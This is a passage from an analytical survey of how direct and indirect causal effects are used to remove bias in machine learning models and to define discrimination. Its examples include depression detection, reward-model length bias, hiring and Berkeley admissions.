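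It is also unclear whether the method removes the picture's shortcut. The paper defines the TIE with the actual picture in both terms, which would subtract the picture's direct path along with the question's. But its formula for choosing an answer replaces the picture with missing input in the second term, as CF-VQA does.

With S-MRL, PW-VQA reached 60.26 percent accuracy on VQA-CP v2, compared with 55.05 for CF-VQA. Almost all the improvement was on number questions, where accuracy rose from 21.50 to 59.13 percent, while yes/no accuracy fell slightly. Much of the gain seems to come from a new fusion function rather than the revised graph. With a third base model, SAN, the fusion function alone raised accuracy on number questions from 12.4 to 37.6 percent, and the full method raised it to 57.7. The fusion function has an adjustable exponent, for which Vosoughi and colleagues tried eleven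 values and kept the best. PW-VQA's 59 percent accuracy on number questions is far above the 43 percent it achieves on VQA v2, as was also the case for CF-VQA on yes/no questions.

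## What the total indirect effect measures once the direct path is called bias

Hu and colleagues, who adapted CF-VQA to correct for gender in depression detection, state its underlying idea in general terms: if we treat the direct effect as bias, the total indirect effect (TIE) measures the unbiased effect. Whether this is true depends on what information each path carries and how the model combines the paths.

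### The depression detector

Depression is about twice as common among women as among men, so a depression detector trained on recorded speech can learn to use gender as a shortcut. Hu and colleagues used recordings of clinical interviews conducted by a virtual agent. The label "depressed" comes from each participant's answers to a symptom questionnaire. In the training set of 142 people, 24 of 63 women (38 percent) and 19 of 79 men (24 percent) were depressed. In the test set of 47, the rates were almost equal (7 of 24 women and 7 of 23 men), so relying on gender doesn't help a detector there.

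In their causal graph, the speaker's gender and the acoustic cues in the recording both affect a fused feature, which affects the diagnosis. Gender also affects the diagnosis directly, through the arrow they call bias. The graph has no arrow from gender to the acoustic cues.

The detector has two branches. The gender branch takes only the speaker's gender as input and produces a score a for each diagnosis. The fused branch condenses the recording into 64 or 256 numbers, depending on the audio network, then appends the speaker's gender and produces a score b. The full score is log σ(a + b), which is the SUM function from CF-VQA with the image branch removed.

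Training penalises errors in the gender branch's predictions and in the full predictions. As in CF-VQA, a learned constant, here called ε, stands in for the fused score when there is no input. The detector then chooses the diagnosis with the larger value of

TIE = log σ(a + b) − log σ(a + ε)

Going from ε to b restores the recording and the gender input to the fused branch at the same time. So this is the joint effect of the recording and of gender through the fused branch, not the indirect effect of gender. The gender score is the same in both terms.

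### What remains of the gender score

If the detector simply added its two scores, the TIE would be (a + b) − (a + ε) = b − ε, and the gender score would cancel. With the function that Hu and colleagues chose, it does not. Since log σ(x) = x − log(1 + e^x),

TIE = (b − ε) − log[(1 + e^(a+b)) / (1 + e^(a+ε))]

The last term still contains a. When a is very negative, this term is close to zero and the TIE is close to b − ε. When a is large, both log σ terms are close to zero, and so is the TIE. With b = 2 and ε = 0, the TIE is 1.43 when the gender score a is −2, 0.57 when it is 0 and 0.11 when it is 2. The same evidence from the fused branch therefore counts about thirteen times as much when gender makes a diagnosis look unlikely as when gender makes it look likely.

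Other fusion functions behave differently. The table uses two-branch versions of the functions from visual question answering, again with b = 2 and ε = 0.

| Fusion function | TIE at a = −2 | TIE at a = 0 | TIE at a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, a + b | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| SUM, log σ(a + b) | 1.43 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Harmonic, log(P/(1 + P)) with P = σ(a)σ(b) | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| RUBi, b · σ(a) | 0.24 | 1.00 | 1.76 |

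A higher direct score shrinks the total indirect effect (TIE) under SUM and Harmonic but enlarges it under RUBi's multiplication, where the TIE is (b − ε) · σ(a). So the TIE can still depend on the direct score after the direct effect is subtracted, even though the subtraction is supposed to remove that score's influence.

The direct score cancels for every input only if the fusion function is a sum of separate terms, one for each branch. There is then no interaction, and the TIE equals the natural indirect effect (NIE). Learned-Mixin shows how easily this fails. Niu and colleagues write its fused score as log σ(b) + g · log σ(a), where the network sets the weight g for each example. The TIE is

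log σ(b) − log σ(ε) + (g − g\*) · log σ(a)

where g\* is the weight for missing input. The direct score drops out only when g equals g\*.

Holding the gender score at a fixed reference a\* in both terms would remove the dependence on a. This gives the NIE, log σ(a\* + b) − log σ(a\* + ε), which is 0.57 when a\* = 0, whatever the speaker's gender score. If the reference is the same for both diagnoses, choosing the diagnosis with the higher NIE is the same as choosing the one with the higher fused score. Niu and colleagues preferred the TIE in order to keep useful context from the question. That reason does not apply to depression, because gender does not rule out either diagnosis.

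### A separate threshold for each gender

A decision between two diagnoses depends only on which has the larger TIE. This simplifies the correction considerably. The detector converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function, under which the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Let p be the probability of depression according to the full scores, and p_g the probability according to log σ(a + ε), which uses gender alone. "Depressed" has the larger TIE exactly when

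p > p_g

The data record two genders, and ε is the same for everyone, so p_g has one value for women and another for men. Subtracting it is therefore equivalent to giving each gender its own threshold. Hu and colleagues mention separate thresholds as an older remedy and object that this approach corrects only the final output, leaving biased representations inside the model. At diagnosis, their subtraction also corrects only the final output, although training the branches together may have changed the representations.

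If the gender branch reproduces the rates in the training data, the threshold lies between 38 and 50 percent for women and between 24 and 50 percent for men, depending on ε. At the lower end, the detector flags anyone whose recording raises their estimated probability of depression above the training-data rate for their gender. It would then label a man with an estimated probability of 30 percent as depressed, but not a woman with 35 percent.

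An invented example shows how this can reverse a bias. Let ε = 0, and let the gender scores match the training rates, with −0.24 for "depressed" and 0.24 for "not depressed" for a woman, and −0.57 and 0.57 for a man. Both speakers have a fused score of 1 for "depressed" and 2 for "not depressed".

| Speaker | Probability of depression | Threshold | Diagnosis by full score | Diagnosis by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
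| Woman | 43% | 44% | Not depressed | Not depressed |
| Man | 39% | 36% | Not depressed | Depressed |

The fused branch favours "not depressed" equally for both speakers, and with additive fusion both would be classified that way. The full score makes depression look less likely for the man because of his gender. After the subtraction, only the man is diagnosed with depression, again because of his gender.

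Gender cannot change the decision when ε lies between the fused scores of the two diagnoses. The TIE is positive when b is above ε and negative when b is below it, so the diagnosis with the higher fused score is always chosen.

### What changed for 47 people

Hu and colleagues tested the method with two audio networks, STA and NetVLAD. Accuracy rose from 0.681 to 0.702 with STA and from 0.809 to 0.830 with NetVLAD. The test set had 47 people, so each gain is one more person diagnosed correctly.

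For fairness, they divided the share of women diagnosed as depressed by the share of men. This ratio fell from 2.635 to 0.719 with STA and from 1.917 to 0.745 with NetVLAD. They call the new values more equitable. Both are closer to 1 but are now below it, so men are diagnosed as depressed 1.39 times as often as women with STA and 1.34 times as often with NetVLAD.

The reported ratios, accuracies and F1-scores together determine how many people of each kind the detectors flagged. (An F1-score combines how many of the flagged people are really depressed with how many of the depressed people are flagged. Here it is averaged over both diagnoses.)

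| Detector | Depressed women found (of 7) | Depressed men found (of 7) | Other women flagged (of 17) | Other men flagged (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STA, unmodified | 5 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| STA, corrected | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| NetVLAD, unmodified | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| NetVLAD, corrected | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

With STA, the corrected network found two more depressed men but two fewer depressed women, so the total stayed at 7 of 14. Its accuracy rose because it raised one fewer false alarm. With NetVLAD, the number of depressed people found rose from 10 to 11. Neither network diagnosed more men correctly, because each additional depressed man it found came with an additional false alarm among the men. Hu and colleagues also report that the gap in accuracy between women and men narrowed, from 2.9 to 1.3 percentage points with STA and from 3.4 to 0.7 with NetVLAD. It narrowed because each network diagnosed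 one more woman correctly.

They compared their method with two simpler remedies. Sub-sampling trains on equal numbers of depressed and non-depressed women and men, which here meant discarding almost half the data to keep 19 people in each group. It brought the ratio to 0.958 with STA and 0.839 with NetVLAD, closer to parity than the subtraction did. But it lowered the F1-score from 0.626 to 0.593 with STA and from 0.776 to 0.726 with NetVLAD, whereas the subtraction raised it to 0.644 and 0.804. With STA, sub-sampling flagged seven women and seven men as depressed, which matched the true totals, but only three of those women and three of those men were depressed. Data augmentation creates artificial examples by blending the features of people with the same gender and diagnosis. It gave a ratio of 1.369 with both networks, about as far from parity as the subtraction but in the other direction,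 and F1-scores of 0.639 with STA and 0.783 with NetVLAD.

The lower threshold for men could explain why the corrected detectors flagged more of them, but not why STA flagged 6 women instead of 11. If the gender branch had learned the training rates, the threshold for women would also be below 50 percent, which could not reduce the number flagged. Either joint training changed the full predictions, or the gender branch learned something other than the training rates. Diagnoses made without the subtraction, from the full score and from the fused branch alone, would help separate these explanations, but Hu and colleagues compared the finished method only with the unmodified networks and the two simpler remedies.

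### Four conditions

The TIE measures an unbiased effect only if four conditions hold:

1. The direct path carries nothing but bias.
2. The mediated path carries no bias.
3. The interaction between the paths belongs with the mediated part.
4. The trained branches correspond to the arrows in the graph.

The assumption that the direct path carries only bias is false for questions, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge. Whether it holds for gender depends on the population. In the test set, depression was equally common among women and men, so gender gave no information about who was depressed. Where depression is twice as common among women, gender is evidence, and ignoring it makes the estimated probabilities less accurate. A clinic might still have good fairness reasons to ignore gender, but they do not follow from the causal graph.

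**No bias on the mediated path.** The depression detector fails this condition because its fused branch receives the speaker's gender as an input. Removing that input would not be enough, since voices usually reveal gender too. Hu and colleagues say their training loss makes the fused branch learn without bias, but nothing in the loss penalises that branch for using gender.

The labels may also be biased. Hu and colleagues cite a hypothesis that men report symptoms of depression less readily than women. If so, some depressed men in the training data are labeled "not depressed", and the fused branch learns to associate the way they speak with that label. Subtracting the gender branch cannot correct this.

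A more direct test would be to keep each recording the same, switch the gender input between female and male, and count how many diagnoses change. This would measure the exact effect of that input on the detector, but not the effect of gender on the voice.

The gender score affects the TIE only through the interaction. Counting the interaction as mediated can make sense when explaining a decision, but here it keeps part of the influence the correction was supposed to remove. Reporting the NIE as well would show how much of that influence remains. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), a study of groups of components inside language models, defines both effects, though it calls the TIE the natural indirect effect.

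The full score depends only on the sum of the gender score a and the fused score b, but the TIE also depends on how that sum is divided. With ε = 0, the TIE is 0.35 when a = 0.5 and b = 1.5, and 0.07 when the two scores are swapped. The gender branch's own training loss limits how the sum can be divided. But that branch also learns from errors in the full predictions, so its score need not equal the contribution of gender alone, as the arrow in the causal graph requires.

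*CausalDisenSeg* (2026), a method for outlining tumours in brain scans, has a related problem. Its stated aim is to eliminate the natural direct effect (NDE). It gives a small extra network only the features treated as bias, and trains the system so that this network cannot predict the tumour from them. But if the extra network can predict the tumour, this shows only that the features contain information about it, not that the main network uses that information.

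### Length as bias in the grading of mathematics

A process reward model grades each step of a mathematical solution. Developers use the grades to choose between solutions or to train language models. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that such models give higher grades to wordier steps. They lengthened steps by repeating them or by having a language model rewrite them, then compared the grades. In a manual check of 300 pairs, 95.3 percent of the rewritten sentences kept their original meaning. Because they changed the length while holding the content nearly fixed, the evidence for a bias is much stronger here than in the depression study.

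In their graph, a step determines its own length and logical correctness, and both affect the grade. Zheng and colleagues treat the arrow from length to grade as the direct path to remove. They train a second network, the bias estimator, to track length, and calculate the corrected grade as

(r − c) · σ(β) − αℓ

Here r is the original grade (between 0 and 1), β is the bias estimator's output, and ℓ is the length in tokens, the word pieces that language models process. The researchers set c and α.

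Apart from the penalty αℓ, this is the TIE for RUBi's fusion function, so the bias score remains as a multiplier. Suppose r is 0.9 and σ(β) rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If c is 0.7, the first term rises from 0.10 to 0.14, so a higher bias score raises the grade. If c is 1.1, the term falls from −0.10 to −0.14, so a higher bias score lowers it. Zheng and colleagues got their best accuracy with c = 1.1 on solutions written by the language model Llama-3-70B, and with c = 0.7 on solutions by MetaMath-Mistral-7B. At the best settings, then, whether the supposed bias raises or lowers the grade of a good step depends on which model wrote the solution.

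In a test of the method, the reward model graded 16 solutions to each problem, eight original and eight lengthened, and its top choice was checked for correctness. With solutions from Llama-3-70B, accuracy rose from 44.8 to 49.2 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 71.0 to 73.8 percent on GSM-Plus, a set of easier word problems. The average length of the chosen solutions fell from 440 to 258 tokens, partly because half the candidates had been padded. The gain in accuracy is better evidence for the method, because choosing the shorter version of the same solution would not make it more correct. Accuracy on MATH500 also rose with solutions from stronger models, from 85.2 to 90.4 percent for Qwen3-Next-80B and from 89.6 to 91.6 percent for DeepSeek-v3.1.

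As with CF-VQA, much of the improvement depended on joint training. With Llama-3-70B and no length penalty, adding the bias estimator to an existing reward model raised average accuracy on the two sets only from 57.9 to 58.2 percent. Training the two networks together raised it to 60.7 percent, and adding the length penalty raised it to 61.5 percent.

The four conditions hold only in part. Length is only partly bias, since Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that very short steps often fail to convey valid reasoning. Besides correctness, the part they keep includes other influences on the grade from their graph, such as fluency, which they consider minor. The interaction also remains, in the multiplier σ(β).

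They took the most care over the fourth condition. To stop the bias estimator from judging the content, they scramble its input by replacing each token with one up to five places away in the model's vocabulary list. This garbles the meaning but preserves the length. Without the scrambling, accuracy fell to 47.2 percent on MATH500 and 71.4 percent on GSM-Plus, which they attribute to the estimator picking up meaning. They also penalise any correlation between the main grade and length. They still call the estimated effect of length a proxy, because nobody can observe a step that keeps its length but loses all its content.

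### When the context is the mediator

A causal graph does not determine which path is biased. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, reverse the usual labels. They study language models that detect sarcasm or sentiment in online posts from both text and images. In the sarcasm training data, the word "weather" and pictures of ceramic mugs appear unusually often in sarcastic posts, so a model can learn to treat them as signs of sarcasm. Wu and colleagues treat such incidental context as the mediator, so they count the indirect effect as bias and call the natural direct effect the unbiased result.

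Their simplest method runs the model three times. It produces probabilities p_0 from the whole post, p_i from the incidental parts of the image and p_t from the incidental parts of the text. The corrected score is

p_0 − αp_i − βp_t

They choose the weights α and β, between 0 and 1, to get the best F1-score on validation data.

With a weight of 1 and only one kind of context, this subtraction gives the total direct effect, which includes the interaction, rather than the natural direct effect. Removing the core content while keeping the context gives Y(x\*, M_x), and subtracting that from the full outcome gives Y(x, M_x) − Y(x\*, M_x). So Hu and colleagues keep what they call the indirect effect, Wu and colleagues keep what they call the direct effect, and both keep the interaction. With weights below 1, the result is an adjustment tuned for performance and does not match any of the effects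 defined earlier.

The gains were small. With the model Qwen2-VL, the F1-score for sarcasm rose from 85.54 to 86.21. For sentiment, accuracy rose from 69.79 to 71.46 percent, but the F1-score averaged over the classes fell from 61.15 to 60.68. A more elaborate version also trains on the incidental context with deliberately wrong labels and uses a router to select which posts to correct. It reached F1-scores of 87.20 for sarcasm and 62.42 for sentiment.

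Wu and colleagues use a router partly because context is not always misleading. They leave a post uncorrected if both kinds of context make the correct answer more likely than the whole post does, so they accept that the path they call biased can carry useful information. The router left 2,233 of 2,409 test posts uncorrected. It detected only 13 percent of the posts that needed correction for text alone and 6.5 percent of those that needed it for the image alone.

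The method also relies on a language model to separate the core content from its context, and Wu and colleagues warn that the model's mistakes carry over into the correction. They acknowledge that a linear subtraction may not fully remove bias if context and content interact.

### Using the effects to label examples

Direct and indirect effects also have uses other than subtraction. In *Unveiling Modality Bias*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) use them to sort the examples in two collections of true and false news posts, Fakeddit and MMFakeBench. They want to know whether a detector can judge a post from the picture alone, the text alone or only both together.

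Their graph divides the picture into a core entity and irrelevant content, and the text into core words and irrelevant words. Each of the four has a direct path to the verdict, and the core entity and core words also have a path through a fused branch. The method computes the direct effect of each of the four and the TIE of the two core elements. It labels the post as biased towards the picture or the text if the largest effect is a direct effect, and as balanced if it is a TIE.

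The fusion function adds the fused branch's score to the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of each direct score. Because these terms are simply added, the direct score cancels from the TIE, which avoids the problem with the interaction between branches. But tanh lies between −1 and 1, so no direct effect can exceed 2, while the effect through the fused branch has no such limit. Which effect is larger therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores, and large fused scores favour the label "balanced".

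Three annotators labelled 300 posts from each collection. The causal method's labels matched theirs on 64.67 percent of the Fakeddit posts and 68.33 percent of the MMFakeBench posts. Labelling every post "balanced" would have matched more often, because the annotators considered about three quarters of the posts balanced, but it would have found no biased posts. Combining the causal method with two other measures by majority vote raised agreement to 79.33 and 83.33 percent.

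The labels also depended on the detectors behind the branches. When Lin and colleagues replaced the detector that reads both picture and text, the causal method's agreement on the same MMFakeBench posts fell from 68.33 to 44.00 percent. The branches are separately trained detectors joined by a formula, so the effects depend on the detectors and the formula as well as the posts.

Calling the direct path bias is also questionable here. One of their examples of text bias is a post with the caption "Adolf Hitler comes back to life". A reader can rightly reject this without looking at the picture. Conversely, a fused branch that receives both picture and text may rely on only one of them, and the method would count its effect as balanced.

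### Reducing the total effect instead

Some researchers reduce the total effect instead of choosing a path to subtract. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) measures the total effect by comparing a model's output for an input with its output for a counterfactual version of that input, and adjusts the model's internal activations to make the difference smaller. It uses the natural direct and indirect effects through each layer only to show which pathways the adjustment has changed. Bias that moves from the direct path to the mediated one still counts against the correction, but so does any legitimate influence of the changed attribute.

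## Discrimination: deciding which causal paths are unfair

A causal graph of a hiring decision can show that gender affects the outcome directly, through qualifications, or both. Whether either effect is wrong is a legal or moral question, and people who agree on the whole graph can still disagree about the answer. The researchers who subtracted the effect of gender or question wording had already made that judgment when they called one path "bias".

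### The court's test as a direct effect

In his 2001 paper, Pearl quotes an American appeals court's ruling in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* (1996). According to the court, the central question in any employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race, age, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same".

Pearl translates this test into a natural direct effect (NDE). X is gender, with male as the reference value x\* and female as x, M is the applicant's qualifications, and Y is the hiring decision. Keeping everything else the same means keeping M at M_x\*, so the test compares Y(x, M_x\*) with Y(x\*, M_x\*). The average difference is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them.

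Suppose that 60 percent of male applicants and 40 percent of female applicants have a degree. The employer hires 50 percent of the men with a degree, 30 percent of the women with a degree and 10 percent of applicants without one. If nothing confounds these relationships, the average hiring rates are as follows.

| | With men's qualifications | With women's qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as men | 34% | 26% |
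| Treated as women | 22% | 18% |

The firm hires 34 percent of men and 18 percent of women, a gap of 16 percentage points. If it treated men as women and their qualifications stayed the same, their hiring rate would fall to 22 percent, so the natural direct effect (NDE) is 12 points. But if a woman sues, holding "everything else" equal means holding her own qualifications fixed. Treating women as men would raise their hiring rate from 18 to 26 percent, or 8 points. The two effects differ because a degree helps men more than women at this firm.

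Pearl also uses the natural indirect effect (NIE) to forecast the gap that would remain if the law forbade employers to ask about gender and they had no other way to find out. Any such gap would come through qualifications. In the example, the NIE is the fall from 34 to 26 percent, so the forecast is a gap of 8 points. This assumes that the employer would judge everyone as it used to judge men. If it judged everyone as it used to judge women, the gap would be 4 points, between 22 and 18 percent. If it could guess gender from a first name or a career break, some of the direct effect would remain.

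The court's test does not cover all of American law either. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) points out that the main federal statute on employment discrimination also forbids practices in which race or sex was a "motivating factor" alongside other factors.

### Competing views of which paths are unfair

On the narrowest view, only the direct path is unfair. The argument is that an employer is responsible for its own decisions, but not for the schools that gave men and women different qualifications. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) connects this view to the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, which forbids using a protected attribute such as race or sex in the decision.

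The main difficulty is that discrimination can work through proxies. In redlining, a bank refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods, whose racial make-up differs from that of the neighbourhoods it serves. If the graph includes the neighbourhood, race may have no direct effect on the bank's decision. An employer could make a direct effect disappear by recording another variable. Suppose interviewers rate each applicant's "fit" and give women lower ratings because they are women. If hiring depends only on the rating, gender has no direct effect on hiring, but the interviewers' prejudice still affects who gets the job.

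A broader view therefore counts some mediated paths as unfair. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes a machine learning approach in which the analyst measures the effect of race along each path and keeps only the effects along paths deemed fair. Disparate impact is a similar idea in American law, covering neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group. An employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity. A degree requirement might be justified for an engineer but not for a warehouse worker, even though the graph would be the same for both jobs and the effects could be the same size.

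Qualifications that discrimination has shaped are harder to classify. If schools steered girls away from mathematics, a mathematics test may predict job performance and also carry the schools' unfairness into hiring. People can agree on all the causal facts and still disagree about whether using the test is fair. Some may say that the schools are responsible for the remedy, and others that employers should not also deny jobs to women whose education has already suffered.

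On the broadest view, any effect of the protected attribute on the decision is unfair. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed one such criterion, counterfactual fairness, in 2017. It requires that a person would have received the same decision if their protected attribute had been different and everything it affects had changed accordingly. This view suits people who think the gaps in qualifications are themselves unjust. Its drawback is that the employer must ignore or offset qualifications that matter for the work. Demographic parity goes further and requires equal selection rates for each group, whatever the cause of the difference.

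### Berkeley's graduate admissions

All of these views can be tested on a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount that the university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. Within departments, however, the gap disappeared, and women sometimes did slightly better than men. More of the women had applied to departments with many applicants per place, such as the humanities and social sciences.

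A simplified version with two departments reproduces the overall figures. One department admits 60 percent of its applicants and the other 20 percent, regardless of sex. If 60 percent of men and 37.5 percent of women apply to the first, the university admits 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women. The direct effect of sex is zero, and the whole 9-point gap comes through the choice of department.

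Someone who objects only to direct effects would find no discrimination here, but someone who objects to any effect would. The university could not remove the effect through admissions decisions alone without creating a direct effect. If women applied as before, the two departments would have to accept about 75 and 25 percent of them to admit 44 percent overall, compared with 60 and 20 percent of men. The university could instead add places in the crowded department, which would close the gap without treating any applicant differently because of sex.

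The middle view depends on facts that are not in the admissions data. Women may have chosen their departments freely, or teachers may have told them which subjects suited them. The university may have set the number of places according to research funding, or it may have neglected certain subjects because women studied them. The last possibility would trouble almost anyone, but the graph would be the same in every case, with a path from sex to department to admission.

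Even the claim that gender had no direct effect on admission requires assumptions. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) uses the Berkeley case to explain that different causal structures can produce the same data, so no purely statistical criterion can distinguish them. Pearl's more detailed graph of the case includes the applicants' aptitude, which nobody recorded. If aptitude affects both the choice of department and admission, comparing men and women within a department has the same problem as comparing students who did equal amounts of homework. If the women who applied to a department were stronger than the men, equal admission rates could conceal discrimination against them.

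### Dividing an observed disparity into three parts

The total effect of a protected attribute leaves out part of the disparity that a court would see in the data. Zhang and Bareinboim imagine a company that hires only highly educated people in a society where education makes people less religious, so the company hires fewer believers. Religion has no direct or indirect effect on hiring, so its total effect is zero, even in the extreme case they analyse, where the company hires every non-believer and no believers.

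They call the part that comes from common causes, such as education in this example, the spurious effect. Their "causal explanation formula" divides the observed disparity as follows:

E(Y | X = x) − E(Y | X = x\*) = DE(x\* → x) − IE(x → x\*) − SE(x → x\*)

DE, IE and SE are the counterfactual direct, indirect and spurious effects. The last two have minus signs because they describe the reverse change, from x to x\*. With the signs turned round, the three contributions are

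Direct: E[Y(x, M_x\*) − Y(x\*, M_x\*) | X = x\*]

Indirect: E[Y(x, M_x) − Y(x, M_x\*) | X = x\*]

Spurious: E[Y(x, M_x) | X = x] − E[Y(x, M_x) | X = x\*]

The direct and indirect contributions are the NDE and the total indirect effect (TIE), averaged over people who actually belong to the reference group. The spurious contribution is the difference there would be between the two groups if X were x for everyone, so none of it is caused by X. In the religion example, the direct and indirect contributions are zero and the spurious contribution is −1.

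If Z contains every common cause, and there are no hidden ones, we can estimate all three from ordinary data. The direct contribution, for example, is

Σ_z Σ_m [E(Y | x, m, z) − E(Y | x\*, m, z)] P(m | x\*, z) P(z | x\*)

which applies the mediation formula at each level of Z and then weights the levels by how common they are in the reference group.

Zhang and Bareinboim also give a version that starts from the other group and counts the interaction as direct. In the degrees example, which has no confounding, their first version attributes 12 of the 16 points to the direct path and 4 to qualifications, while the other version attributes 8 to each. An employer and a plaintiff who agreed that only the direct path was unfair could still report different amounts of discrimination from the same data.

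Direct and indirect effects can be large even when the disparity between groups is small. In one simulation, each effect was about 80 percentage points in size, but the two groups' outcomes differed by less than 1 point, so a test for demographic parity would have found almost no violation.

Another simulation has a disparity of 35.2 points, of which 23.1 are spurious, 7.5 direct and 4.6 indirect. (One equation in the paper swaps the spurious and indirect figures, but its comparison of policies confirms the order here.) Zhang and Bareinboim compare three policies, each of which disables one kind of path, and prefer the one that leaves the smallest disparity. That policy disables the spurious path and leaves 12.1 points. But the path that contributes most to a disparity is not necessarily the unfair one. Zhang and Bareinboim call all three contributions "discrimination", yet in their religion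 example the spurious path runs through education, which they describe as a legitimate criterion for the job.

A direct effect can also be a remedy. American courts require affirmative action to be "narrowly tailored", and Zhang and Bareinboim propose a numerical definition. Under their definition, a direct preference for the disadvantaged group is narrowly tailored if it is no larger than the gap that remains through the other paths. In the two-department version of Berkeley, accepting 75 and 25 percent of women would exactly reach this limit. Someone who considers every direct effect unfair would reject such a policy however small the preference.

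### Removing chosen effects from generated text

Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, leave these choices to the user. In their main example, an analyst needs invented job applicants to test an employment service, and asks a language model for stories about people of a given sex and age. The analyst wants no direct effect of sex on employment or salary, but is willing to keep differences that come through education. Their system, CFG, works in five steps:

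1. A language model identifies the attributes in the request and notes which ones the user has supplied.
2. CFG estimates from population data, such as a census survey, how these attributes occur together.
3. It takes a causal graph from a library or asks a language model to propose one.
4. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove and which variables to exempt as business necessities. CFG adapts the population data to match.
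5. CFG draws a complete set of attributes from the adapted data, and the language model writes a story around them.

The adaptation in step 4 changes the attributes in causal order and keeps each person's rank. For example, a woman who earns more than 70 percent of comparable women would receive the salary of a man who earns more than 70 percent of comparable men.

A user can also make the reverse request, giving an applicant's age, education and salary and asking for the applicant's sex. CFG then adapts the data before looking up the answer. Okanović and colleagues prove that once all effects of sex are removed, the answer depends only on age. At a given age, the chance that the applicant is a woman would be the same for a salary of $52,000 as for one of $200,000.

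CFG was tested with four language models on three American surveys and one synthetic population. The protected attribute was race in two of the surveys and sex in the third survey and the synthetic population, and the outcomes included income, diabetes and salary. The table gives the average size of each effect in percentage points, first in the original population and then in the stories. An intermediate outcome, such as income, can affect a later one.

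| Effect removed | Intermediate outcomes, before | After | Final outcomes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 5.59 | 0.75 | 6.82 | 1.32 |
| Indirect | 3.33 | 1.04 | 2.62 | 0.97 |
| Spurious | 0.76 | 0.09 | 2.98 | 0.08 |
| All three (total disparity) | 8.65 | 0.64 | 6.56 | 0.54 |

The effects became much smaller, but the "before" figures describe the population, not what the language models write unaided. CFG also chooses the attributes, so the models only have to repeat them, which they did in 98.7 to nearly 100 percent of cases. The results therefore show that CFG can control the facts in a story, but not whether the models associate sex with salary when they choose the facts themselves.

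The test of the education exemption is less convincing. It used salaries in the synthetic population, where sex affects salary directly, through education, and through employment by a path that does not include education.

| Effect removed, with education exempt | Before | After, stories generated in full | After, only sex generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.65 | 2.25 | 1.22 |
| Indirect | 6.96 | 7.26 | 6.33 |
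| Spurious | 4.34 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| All three (total disparity) | 9.27 | 4.15 | 4.06 |

Okanović and colleagues say that the remaining indirect effect is consistent with the exemption. But the exemption covers only paths through education, so removing the route through employment alone should have reduced the indirect effect. Instead, it rose slightly in the stories generated in full. When they removed everything not exempt, the total disparity fell to about 4 points. If the direct and spurious parts were then close to zero, the permitted paths account for about 4 points, so an indirect effect of 7 points is too large. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their figures how much of an effect is permitted and how much CFG failed to remove.

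Some exemptions are also difficult to compute, because the paths that a lawyer would want to separate can't always be separated using data. For example, a user might want to exempt employment but not education. Education would then have to affect salary as if sex had made no difference to education, and affect employment as if it had, which makes education a recanting witness. CFG can still produce an answer, but only by assuming that people keep their ranks.

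### Whether race or sex can change while all else stays equal

Every calculation so far has changed a person's sex, race or religion while holding something else fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, argues that this is the wrong model of discrimination. She calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", meaning that the word both describes an action and evaluates it. In her view, recognising discrimination requires an account of the social practices that make up a category such as race, and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices, neither of which a counterfactual comparison supplies.

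Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make a similar argument against causal graphs. Causal graphs rely on modularity, the assumption that we can change one arrow and leave the others as they are. Their example is a graph in which being Catholic causes people to attend Sunday Mass and accept the authority of the Pope. The direct effect of being Catholic would be whatever remains when these beliefs and practices are held fixed at those of another religion. But Mass and the papacy are part of what Catholicism is. Individual Catholics do skip Mass, but if all Catholics gave up both, there would be no reason to expect the word "Catholic" to mean the same thing or to affect people's decisions in the same way.

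In the causal graph of Berkeley admissions, sex and choice of department are separate variables. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in our society. Asking how a university would treat women if they applied to mathematics as often as men therefore means asking about a different society, and the answer may not tell us whether the university discriminates in this one.

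They also compare sex with attached earlobes. A university that rejected people for having attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, and perhaps unkindly, but few people would consider this as serious as sex discrimination. Rejecting women is more serious because sex already affects people's education, careers and standing. The graph represents these as separate effects of sex, so the direct effect excludes them.

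The argument is that no well-defined change corresponds to "a different sex, all else equal", and that even a well-defined change would not show whether a practice is wrong. Most replies concern the first claim.

According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant reply in the causal inference literature is that researchers change the perception of race, not race itself. For example, an experimenter can change an employer's belief about an applicant's race by changing the name on the résumé. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, object that the same problem arises for perceived race, because the perception of race is tied to the perception of names, schools and neighbourhoods.

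A second reply treats race as a bundle of features, some of which an experimenter can change. Kohler-Hausmann answers that changing those features may change how they make up race. If researchers flooded a city with résumés from people called Jamal, employers might read the name differently. A third reply, from the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, treats names as signals of race, which can vary while race stays the same. Mossé and colleagues think this works only if schooling, social position and everything else on a résumé are signals too, which leaves race with little content beyond appearance and ancestry.

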